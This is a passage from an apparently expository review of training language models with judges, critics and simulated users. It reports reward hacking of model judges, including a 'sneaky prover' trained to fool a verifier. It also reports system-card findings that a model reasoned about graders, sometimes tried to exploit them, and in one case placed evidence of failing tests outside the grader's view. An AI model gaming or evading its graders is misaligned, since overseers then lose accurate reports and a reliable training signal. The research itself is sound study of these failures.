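Wang tested whether hacking depends on how capable the policy is compared with the judge, using two Qwen2.5 policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges in 12 pairings. The task was school mathematics, and the judges had no reference answers. A 3B judge paired with the smaller policy accepted 57% of the policy's answers to held-out problems at the start and 91% after 150 steps, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1B OLMo 2 judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. When Wang used the true answers as the reward instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge was the cause of that policy's poor results. The smaller policy gained too little to show whether the same was true for it.

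To compare pairings, Wang measured how far the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers, $\text{FPR}$, had moved from its starting value towards 100%:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

The 3B judge had 6.3 times as many parameters as the 0.5B policy, and a 7B judge had 4.9 times as many as the 1.5B policy. Yet $h$ reached one half after about 26 steps in the first pairing and 90 in the second, and levelled off at 0.82 and 0.41. This is evidence against the size gap being the main factor. Across all 12 pairings, hacking tended to level off lower when the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the outset (a rank correlation of −0.69). Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the size gap from that of the judge's initial accuracy, and only one of them had a judge smaller than the policy. Still, the results suggest that a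 weak policy can exploit a flawed judge.

The 7B judge accepted one answer with a simple arithmetic error: every step is right until the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which flaw a policy finds first when a judge has several. Their judges compared the policy's answer with a reference. Such judges sometimes accept an answer with no solution in it at all, such as a stray symbol or an opening phrase with nothing after it. The study followed 14 patterns of this kind. Before training, it measured how often the policy produced each pattern, $\hat p$, and how often the judge accepted it. With $N$ answers per training step, the product is the number of rewards that the pattern can expect to collect:

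$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Training used 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of answers and passes the judge 60% of the time therefore starts with an exposure of 3.1 passing answers per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and passes 90% of the time starts with an exposure of 1.2, even though the judge is more likely to pass it when it appears.

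Without intervention, the policy almost never produced these patterns. They made up 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and no hacking occurred in 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning, at rates that varied independently of the judge's weaknesses. Hacking occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern the policy exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in six of them, and how often the policy produced each pattern identified it in two. Six further runs used only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures predicted different patterns. The exposure-based prediction, made before training, was correct in all six.

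Hacking also occurred only on prompts that the policy usually failed. This follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. In a group of eight, an empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only one to pass, but only +0.58 if five honest answers also pass. Developers tend to use judges for difficult tasks without a clean check, which is where this effect is strongest.

The planted patterns limit what the study shows about ordinary training, where a policy may gradually come to exploit a loophole that no one anticipated. But the study gives a simple mechanism that bears directly on whether the policy learns anything about the judge.

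### Adapting to a judge or modelling it

Lyu and colleagues' account doesn't require the policy to represent the judge. The policy occasionally produces a pattern, the judge accepts it, and the update makes it more frequent. Exposure to a program with a bug that accepts stray symbols would lead to the same outcome. Wang's wrong sums also fit this account. The sudden rise in Liu and colleagues' runs may fit too, since a pattern that starts out rare takes many steps to collect its first few hundred rewards. The Llama policy's text reads as if it addresses an evaluator, but selection among random variations could produce it without the policy representing its reader.

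A policy that only adapts in this way fits one judge as a key fits a lock, without knowing anything about it. Like the policy that met both truthful and lying partners in the two-answer example, it can adjust to different judges only if something in its context shows which one it faces. If the wording of the task indicates which judge it is, the policy can earn more reward by using that clue. It would then be inferring an evaluator's standards from indirect evidence, which is closer to a skill that one agent uses with another.

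Large models do take this step during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In roughly 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from what the task asked for. It sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. These graders include test programs as well as models. In some early episodes, the model considered a grader even though the task never mentioned one. For example, a snapshot of the model had to add a post to a company's scheduling tool, and it worked out from the wording of the request which features of the post a grader would probably check. The likely clues that a grader was involved were a bare test machine and unusually detailed instructions.

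The 0.1% counts only what the model wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic also examined tens of thousands of sampled episodes with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. In around 5% of the episodes, the tool found signs of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned, and in 0.5% the signs suggested an attempt to exploit the grader. Anthropic does not trust the tool to give exact rates. The company found no clear cases of such written reasoning in the finished model, and no increase in bad behaviour. But none of its evaluations tested specifically for a model that games its training, and Anthropic agreed with a reviewer (another of its models) that better measurements were desirable.

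A later experiment suggests that these internal signs affect the model's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic studied a variant of Claude Mythos 5 in coding tasks. Signs of a grader were much more common in tasks whose model graders the company considered easy to exploit, and in those tasks they became more frequent as training went on. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding internal activity, the model's reward fell, and it less often presented minor choices as matters of judgement, advertised its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. The solutions themselves changed little. So at least part of what the model had learned from its graders was how to present work to an evaluator, and this depended on an internal representation of being graded. That is more than learning which outputs score well, although "someone is grading this" is a thin description of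 another agent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that open reasoning about graders was again more common in agentic coding than in training on alignment.

In all these cases the model guesses about an evaluator that has not yet responded. In one incident from Anthropic's internal use of Opus 4.8, the model received the evaluator's response while it could still act on it. A second model read the end of the transcript and told Opus 4.8 to keep working as long as it found failing tests there. Opus 4.8 considered the verdict mistaken. It opened the script that produced the message, worked out how much of the transcript the grader could read, and planned its further output so that the evidence of failure would fall outside that part. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare. Training with an ordinary judge never involves reading another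 model's message, working out what that model can see, and acting on it, so the skill must have come from elsewhere or from general reasoning ability. But training with judges could well encourage the aim of getting past a grader.

### A judge that learns alongside the policy

The judges in the experiments on hacking stayed frozen while the policy trained. Developers can instead keep retraining a reward model on the policy's latest answers. Ackermann and colleagues trace this remedy to the 2017 work on human preferences and describe it as potentially costly. Each round removes some of the reward model's errors, but training then pushes the policy toward others.

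A *prover-verifier game* makes this contest part of training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI ran one on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The prover, which is the policy, writes solutions. The verifier, a much smaller model, learns from labelled solutions to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover earns reward when the verifier accepts its wrong ones. Training alternates between the verifier and the provers, so the verifier learns from the sneaky prover's best attempts and the provers then have to convince a better verifier.

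During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time to check the solutions became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. Both provers had therefore learned something about readers in general, not just the quirks of one small model.

Prover-verifier training is the strongest case for counting a judge as practice with another agent. The verdict depends on what the prover wrote, and the verifier's goal conflicts with the sneaky prover's, so the verifier resembles an opponent more than a fixed scoring rule. But the prover's part in each rollout ends with its solution, so it can't respond to the verdict. Its approach changes between rounds only through weight updates. After training, a prover given an unfamiliar verifier will write in the way its last opponents rewarded, and this training hasn't taught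 it to change its approach after a rejection.

The helpful prover learns to write so that a weaker reader can check its work. This is useful in dealing with other AI systems, because an agent that reports to another often knows more about the task than its reader. The skill is closer to writing a good report than to holding a conversation. If the prover could read the verdict and try again, the verifier would be a critic as well as a judge. In a debate, a judge also gives the final verdict, but the debaters practice replying to each other.

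## The critic: a model that comments in words

Here, "critic" means a model that writes comments in ordinary language, not the value network, which outputs a number the policy never sees. A comment can point to the line where a proof goes wrong, but not every training method lets the policy read the comment.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) combines the two senses of "critic". Its critic estimates how good an action is, as a value network does, but in words. A refining version of the policy uses the estimate to propose a better action. The policy then learns to imitate that action without being given the estimate.

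### Three uses of a critique

Suppose the policy answers a prompt $h_0$ with a draft $a_0$, and the critic writes a comment $b_0$. A developer can give the comment to a judge to help it score the draft more accurately. The developer can also have a model use the comment to write a revision $a_1$, then train the policy to write $a_1$ straight from the prompt. A third option is to keep the comment in the policy's context while the policy revises, and reward the revision. The table shows what each use contributes to the gradient and how well it meets the four conditions.

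| Where the comment goes | What training makes more or less likely | Policy reads it before acting again | Depends on the draft | Using it well changes the reward | Information of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the judge | $\pi_\theta(a_0 \mid h_0)$ | No | Yes | No | Depends |
| Into a revision, then dropped | $\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_0)$ | Only while generating the data | Yes | No | Depends |
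| Into the policy's context | $\pi_\theta(a_1 \mid h_0, a_0, b_0)$ | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reward is for the revision | Depends |

Only the last use trains the policy in a context that contains the critic's words. The final column depends on what the critic can see. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) trains customer-service agents on written critiques. It includes a reviewer that sees exactly what the agent sees, without the reference solution, the scoring criteria, the user's hidden scenario or the database, so the reviewer can contribute only its own analysis.

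### Constitutional AI

The best-known method of training with critiques discards them before training the policy. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to make Anthropic's assistant harmless without having people label harmful answers. They began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.

In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack. The model then gets a fixed instruction to identify what is harmful in its reply, and writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to rewrite the reply, it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

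The final training example contains only the user's question and the revised reply, without the first reply, the critique or either instruction. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This taught the model to write replies like the revised ones, but not how to critique a reply or respond to a critique.

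In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a feedback model picks the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices train the judge that supplies the reward. As in the first stage, the policy receives no criticism.

Bai and colleagues also tried skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision. Critiquing first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still generally better than its drafts. It was probably responding more to the general instruction to remove harmful content than to the specific objections in its critiques.

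### Reinforcement learning with the critique in view

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the critique in the policy's context. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critic was a much larger Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The critic analysed each attempt at a puzzle or mathematics problem, suggested fixes in under 200 words and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The policy then received the question, its own attempt and the critique, and tried again. GRPO maximised the sum of the rewards for the two attempts.

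In one puzzle, the policy had to find the shortest path through a grid and wrongly concluded that none existed. The critic pointed out that a particular downward move was valid, and the policy's second attempt found the path. Under GRPO without a critic, the policy got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid.

This arrangement meets all four conditions, since the larger model can find mistakes that the policy missed. But Song and colleagues note that the objective would still be well defined if meaningless text replaced the critique, so a policy could learn to ignore it. They therefore ran a control that reduced the critique to a single sentence giving the verdict. The policy did worse on its second attempts, which suggests that it had been using the content of the full critiques.

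Song and colleagues were mainly interested in how well the policy answers when no critic is present. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were right.

| Task | Before training | GRPO without a critic | GRPO with critiques in context | Also trained to give the revision at once | Also trained to predict the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
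| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| Binary matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

Practice with a critic did little to improve first attempts, except on the binary matrix puzzle. Two additions changed this. The first trains the policy to write the revision directly from the question, as Constitutional AI does, but weights each revision by how much its reward exceeds the average for first attempts. If a quarter of first attempts are correct, a correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75. Comparing revisions only with each other would give an advantage of zero when all of them are correct.

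The other addition partly lifts the loss mask. The policy learns to predict the critic's comment on its own attempt, by minimising

$$-\log \pi_\theta(b_0 \mid h_0, a_0).$$

This directly trains the policy to anticipate what another model will say. But first attempts may improve for a simpler reason. A failed attempt earns no reward, but the critique of it contains many words about what went wrong, and the policy can learn from all of them.

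*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses critiques only when all eight attempts at a problem fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. GPT-4o reads the failed attempts and summarises the main fault and how to fix it. The policy then makes eight more attempts with this summary inside its reasoning, and another eight if those fail too. Averaged over eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way scored 68.4% without a critic, compared with 61.2% after ordinary GRPO. It also scored highest of the models compared when GPT-4o commented on their answers at test time. Since it was already the better solver, this is weak evidence that it had become better at using criticism.

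### Weighing criticism or complying

In both studies, the policy normally reads a critique only after it has failed. Song and colleagues usually end the rollout once an answer is right, and Li and colleagues call the critic only when all eight attempts are wrong. When its answer is already wrong, the policy can't lose reward by changing it. As in the two-answer example with a partner that never lies, the policy gets no practice in rejecting what it reads.

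Other designs also remove the need for the model to judge whether to trust a critique. One type of critique in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) states the correct answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one, and its comments are sometimes misleading. The method keeps a critique only if it leads to a correct revision and passes a check for usefulness, so the stronger model never trains on the misleading ones.

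Few training experiments deliberately include bad criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, come closest. Their policy answers a science question, receives a comment that challenges the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check, and answers again. The program picks the comment at random, whether or not the answer was right. The reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
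|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The model therefore gets 1.6 fewer points for abandoning a right answer than for keeping it. It gets more points for correcting a wrong answer than for being right both times, which could encourage deliberate mistakes in the first answer, but Xu and colleagues apply the update mainly to the second answer.

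Rewarding only the final answer hardly helped a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. It corrected itself on 3.9% of questions, up from 2.8%, but dropped a right answer on 3.7%, up from 2.7%. With the reward in the table, it corrected itself on 7.3% and dropped a right answer on 2.2%. The full system corrected 13.5% and dropped 4.6%, partly because a separate model settled the final answer.

This is good evidence that the reward can separate useful revision from giving in. But the comments were stock phrases with no information about the question. They fail two of the four conditions, because they do not depend on the policy's answer and the critic has nothing of its own to contribute. The policy learned to recheck its work whatever the tone of the comment. Learning to tell a sound objection from a plausible but mistaken one is harder and would require practice with critics that are informed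 but sometimes wrong.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) tested finished models and found that they give way to a challenge more often when it comes with reasoning, even if the reasoning is incorrect. One would expect this of a model that had seen only well-founded critiques in training, but the finding does not establish the cause.

Training without a critic can also make a model more compliant. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions, then told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. After the first stage of training, this made its accuracy 3.7 percentage points lower than a neutral request to review the answer did. After a final stage that taught the model to prefer its own right answers to its wrong ones,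 the gap was 9.2 points out of 41.1.

Instructions can make up for some of the missing practice. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), four models working as coding agents received mistaken criticism and made unnecessary edits in 56% to 80% of cases. Giving the models a checklist of claims and a rule for when to revise cut this to between 23% and 50%, with no further training.

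### When the critic is the policy

When a policy criticises its own draft, the critic has the same weights and sees the same text as the policy. In the two-answer example, the critic is therefore no better than the policy at identifying the right answer. Its reply is false half the time, so training doesn't push the policy towards the reply or away from it.

Self-critique can still help when checking an answer is easier than finding it, or when a second look turns up something new. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the findings of separate reviews by the same model overlapped by only 52.2%. A second review therefore adds some information, but through more computation rather than through a reviewer with different knowledge or aims.

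Li and colleagues tested self-critique by using a frozen copy of the starting model as critic. The trained policy averaged 65.6%, compared with 61.2% from ordinary GRPO. The critic had outside help, since it also received the verifier's results, which showed that every attempt had failed. The extra attempts probably don't account for the whole gain, because a 1.7-billion-parameter critic in the same arrangement produced only 61.3%. A model of the policy's own size can apparently give useful advice once an outside check has established that the answer is wrong.

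Song and colleagues tested self-critique without that help. They rewarded the policy for writing critiques that led to better second attempts, but on mathematics this barely increased what it gained from criticising itself at test time. When they also trained it to predict the larger model's critiques, self-critique became much more useful, though the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

### Training the critic

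According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically use one model both to write and to criticise, although dedicated critics consistently do better. An early dedicated critic was OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

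On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who checked its critique confirmed a serious fault in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques marked such answers down by as much only 6% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead the people it was meant to help. The model that wrote the code never read the critiques, which were meant to improve human ratings.

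A critique that people like may not help a model revise its answer. *RefCritic* (2025) therefore rewards the critic for a correct verdict and for how much its comments improve the revision, and *Critique-RL* (2025) bases the critic's reward on the other model's first and revised answers. The critic is now the model being trained, and its reward depends on how another model responds to its comments. It practices writing for a reader, much as the helpful prover does, but it never has to answer an objection because there is only one round.

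*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trained both sides of the exchange. Three copies of Llama-3.1-8B act in turn. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticises it, and a refiner reads both and writes the final answer. For each training question, *MALT* samples three drafts, three critiques of each draft and three revisions for each critique, which gives 27 final answers. A correct final answer has value 1 and a wrong one 0. The value of a critique is the average over its three revisions, and the value of a draft is the average over its three critiques.

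Suppose a draft gets three critiques, and three, two and none of their three revisions are right. The critiques' values are then 1, 0.67 and 0, and the draft's value is the average, 0.56. Outputs above 0.5 count as good, so only the last critique counts as bad. Each copy is then fine-tuned on good outputs for its role, and the verifier and refiner also learn from pairs of good and bad outputs for the same input. Each critique therefore gets its own training signal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* reports that this is rare in multi-agent training.

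| Accuracy (%) | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 49.5 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| Three untrained roles | 51.8 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Three trained roles | 52.3 | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Three untrained roles, majority of three runs | 53.5 | 79.0 | 87.0 |
| Three trained roles, majority of three runs | 57.3 | 81.5 | 90.5 |

Motwani and colleagues report relative gains of 15.66%, 9.40% and 7.42%, but these compare the last row, which uses nine model calls, with the first, which uses one. With the same voting, trained roles scored 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher than untrained ones. Without voting, training made almost no difference. Scores also varied by about two points or more between runs in most cases, so the benefit of training is smaller and less certain than the reported gains.

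The refiner's training data do include some practice in resisting bad advice, because *MALT* doesn't filter out misleading critiques. If one revision follows such a critique and gets the answer wrong while another keeps the right answer, the pair trains the refiner to prefer the second. Replacing the trained refiner with an untrained one lowered the voted score on CommonsenseQA from 81.5% to 75.5%. But each role acts only once per question, so the refiner can't get an objection clarified, and the verifier is never shown whether the refiner had a good reason to reject it.

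## The simulator: a model that plays the user or the world

A simulator replies to whatever the policy writes, for as many turns as the task allows. The policy can therefore ask what a reply meant, whereas the model that read a critique in Motwani and colleagues' system could not ask the critic. Developers use simulated users because a training run needs far more conversations than they could pay people to hold.

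### One conversation, step by step

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trains a chat assistant in a typical way. Each conversation starts from a goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, which a language model has extracted from a real person's chat log. During the conversation, only the simulator sees the goal. It writes the first message, and the two models alternate until the simulator produces an end-of-conversation token or the assistant has replied five times. Two judges then read the goal and the whole conversation, and each scores the conversation from 0 to 10. GRPO updates the assistant using the average of the two scores as the reward.

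In customer service, a program can supply the reward. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), the policy has a rulebook and tools that change a database, and the simulated customer has a request. The customer sends a stop signal when it considers its goal met. A program then compares the final database with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 only if they match, so a pleasant conversation that ends in the wrong booking gets no reward.

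Phan and colleagues write the objective for a frozen simulator as

$$J(\theta;\hat\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_{\theta,\hat\phi}(\cdot \mid c)}\big[R(c,\tau)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the task, including what the user wants, and $\hat\phi$ is the simulator's fixed weights. $P_{\theta,\hat\phi}$ gives the probability of each conversation that the policy, the simulator and any tools can produce together. Training changes only $\theta$, and a mask excludes the user's messages from the loss.

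Training never changes $\hat\phi$, but $\hat\phi$ affects which $\theta$ is best. The developer wants a policy that does well with people but can only train it to do well with this simulator.

### Simulated tools and web pages

A model can also imitate a search engine, a web page or a company's booking system. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes several such methods. DeepAgent, for example, replaces real tool calls with a language model's imitation of them during reinforcement learning. In another case, training on simulated office software worked better than training on the real software, perhaps because the simulation behaved more consistently. The main risk is that the policy takes an action the model simulates poorly, and gets a response that no real system would produce. Some developers prevent this by putting a real database behind the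 simulated tool.

A simulated tool meets the first three conditions and has information that the policy lacks. But it has no aims, and the policy gains nothing by considering what it wants or whether it might be misleading. The policy would learn the same lessons from the real program. The more a simulated tool behaves like a conversation partner, the worse it is as a simulation. For example, a language model may guess what a badly formed request meant and answer it, where the real tool would return an error.

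### What the policy practises

A simulated user with a hidden goal meets all four conditions. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) calls this information gap between user and assistant essential, because the assistant could otherwise complete the task without talking to the user. The policy has to notice that it lacks information, choose a question to ask, and change its plan when the answer is unexpected.

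For *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments around such skills. In one, the simulated user has unstated travel preferences. In another, the policy must guess what the user is thinking of. Fixed rules decide the reward in all eight, and the simulator only writes the replies. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on five environments, with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user, and tested them on all eight, with GPT-4o as the user.

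A good question often earns nothing when the policy asks it, and pays off only later. When each turn received only its own reward, training collapsed. The best method gave every turn in a conversation the same credit and scored the whole conversation by

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a right answer on the third turn is worth 0.81 and one on the tenth turn 0.39. The policy therefore gets credit for questions but loses some of it by asking too many. This method gave the 4-billion-parameter model an average score of 0.53, compared with 0.47 when the rewards were simply added up. The table shows where the trained model improved. Scores are comparable only within a row.

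| Environment | Used in training | Untrained 4B model | Trained 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Finding a hidden number rule | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Customer service | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Solving a story puzzle | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Persuasion | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Guessing what the user has in mind | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Clarifying a vague request | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
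| Answering questions by web search | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The trained model's average was higher than GPT-4o's (0.44), but nearly half the test problems were travel planning, where it gained the most. It improved much less in the environments it had not practised in. The guessing game had only 41 test problems, so the gain there is about five more right answers. Some of the improvement probably also came from learning to use the environments' tool interface, which even strong models had trouble with. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can learn to draw information out of a particular kind of user, but weaker evidence that it learns to do so in general.

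### How simulated users differ from people

Most simulated users are assistants told to play a person, and they tend to keep behaving like assistants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Both groups dealt with the same agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and more like one another. They gave all their information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, people objected, while the simulators changed course without complaint. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The participants were also playing a part from written instructions, so the gap between simulators and real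 customers could be larger.

These habits make the task easier. Phan and colleagues report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks when people played the user, and between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading models did. The habits also remove much of what the policy was supposed to practise. For example, a user who never complains gives the policy no practice in noticing that it has misunderstood.

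Simulated users can also respond to the assistant in the wrong direction. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured flattery on both sides of a conversation. With real people, when one side flattered more, so did the other on the next turn. Simulated users flattered heavily from their first reply, and when they flattered more, the model flattered less. A policy trained on such conversations would learn to handle a dynamic that does not occur with people.

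Some errors are simply failures to play the assigned role. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* that simulators failed to follow 10% to 40% of the parts of their goals. One was supposed to return one item and exchange another, but asked to return both. Others invented credit card details that their instructions said they did not have, or ended the conversation before the agent could respond.

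Such errors can corrupt the reward. Suppose the policy does exactly what the customer asks in all four rollouts of a GRPO group, but in one of them the simulator makes the wrong request. The database check gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the update pushes hardest against doing what the customer said.

But simulated users can also be harder to work with than people. When Qian and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with people in two of their games, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.61 to 0.78 in the guessing game and from 0.18 to 0.30 in the story puzzle. GPT-4o had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", whereas people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. Qian and colleagues did not report how an untrained model did with people, so the rise shows only that people were more helpful players than GPT-4o.

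### Learning the simulator's habits

Suh and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by changing only the simulator. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with four simulated users, all based on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players. One had only instructions, one began from a real person's first message, and one also had a randomly chosen personality. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on the human side of WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

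An assistant can learn to exploit one simulator's quirks without giving better replies. To detect this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators that were not used to train it. They also had 283 people work on a blog post, story or personal statement with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn. The table compares the plain role-player with the simulator trained on human messages. Scores with simulated users are judges' ratings, rescaled to 0–100.

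| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the human-data simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| With the human-data simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| With a second simulator, trained on later human data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| With people: how often they preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-player gained 20 points with its training partner, 12 with the simulators based on human data, and nothing measurable with people. The judges had also supplied the training reward, so some of the 12 points may come from the assistant learning to exploit them. Either way, an assistant that improves with a simulator it did not train with may still not improve with people.

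Replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter model did not produce a significantly better assistant. A stronger model plays the user more fluently, but it does not necessarily behave more like a typical user. Size did help when the simulators were trained on human messages. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, assistants trained with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of these simulators beat the untrained assistant 68.4% and 75.0% of the time, respectively.

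Suh and colleagues' explanation is that the role-player's replies are so predictable that the assistant sees only a narrow range of conversations. This fits the finding that the assistant trained with a role-player fell further behind as conversations with the human-data simulator went on. However, better practice mostly improved how the assistant wrote. On WildBench, the gap between the assistants was largest for creative writing and not significant for mathematics or coding, and participants praised replies that felt more personal and natural. It is less clear from the experiment whether the assistant had become better at finding out what people wanted.

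### Simulators trained to resemble people

The obvious remedy is to train the simulator on messages people wrote. The simplest way is to reverse the usual fine-tuning, so that the model predicts the user's messages and reads the assistant's as context. This teaches the model how people write, but it may not stick to a given goal or play the user well in a given kind of task. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, four models built to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general-purpose models.

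Other developers reward the simulator for seeming human. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a judge a real person's reply and the simulator's, and ask which one the person wrote. The judge's answer is a score $s$ from 1 (certainly the real one) to 7 (certainly the simulator's), and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

Because of the cap at 5, the simulator gets no extra reward for seeming more human than the real person, which early versions had learned to do. The researchers then asked 360 people to make the same choice. In chat, people mistook the simulator's reply for the real one 49% of the time before this stage of training and 57% after it. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the human test shows no clear need for this stage in chat. On Reddit discussions, the training raised the score from 41% to 50%.

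A human-sounding simulator can still wander off its task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) therefore combines several rewards:

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Naturalness is the probability that a small classifier mistakes the simulator's messages for a real user's. Coverage measures how completely the simulator pursues its goal, and termination concerns how it ends the conversation. Quality is either 0 or 1, so a conversation that fails basic checks scores 0 overall, however natural it sounds. Mehri and colleagues worked only on goals. They trained simulators to track which parts of their goal remained, which made them up to 14.1 percentage points more successful at following it.

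Phan and colleagues' simulator, MIMESIS, goes furthest in making simulated users difficult. It learns first from the human side of conversations, then from a dataset in which people explained why they had sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for showing 13 behaviours found in that dataset, such as judging replies by criteria it has not mentioned, changing its demands, or refusing to clarify. The 9-billion-parameter version later served as a frozen training partner in Qian and colleagues' eight environments, three of which the researchers kept for testing.

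Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 with nine simulated users they had not trained with, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and the coaching method that uses the simulator's private thoughts raised the average to 31.1. This is good evidence that practice with awkward users transfers to other simulated users. But Phan and colleagues did not test the agents with people, and Suh and colleagues' role-player shows why that test matters.

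### When the simulated user also gives the score

Naous and colleagues tested whether their simulated users' private ratings can replace a separate judge. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with different combinations of simulator and reward, then measured how many of WildBench's checklist requirements its answers met.

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met (%) | Training computation (10¹⁹ operations) |
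|---|---|---|---|
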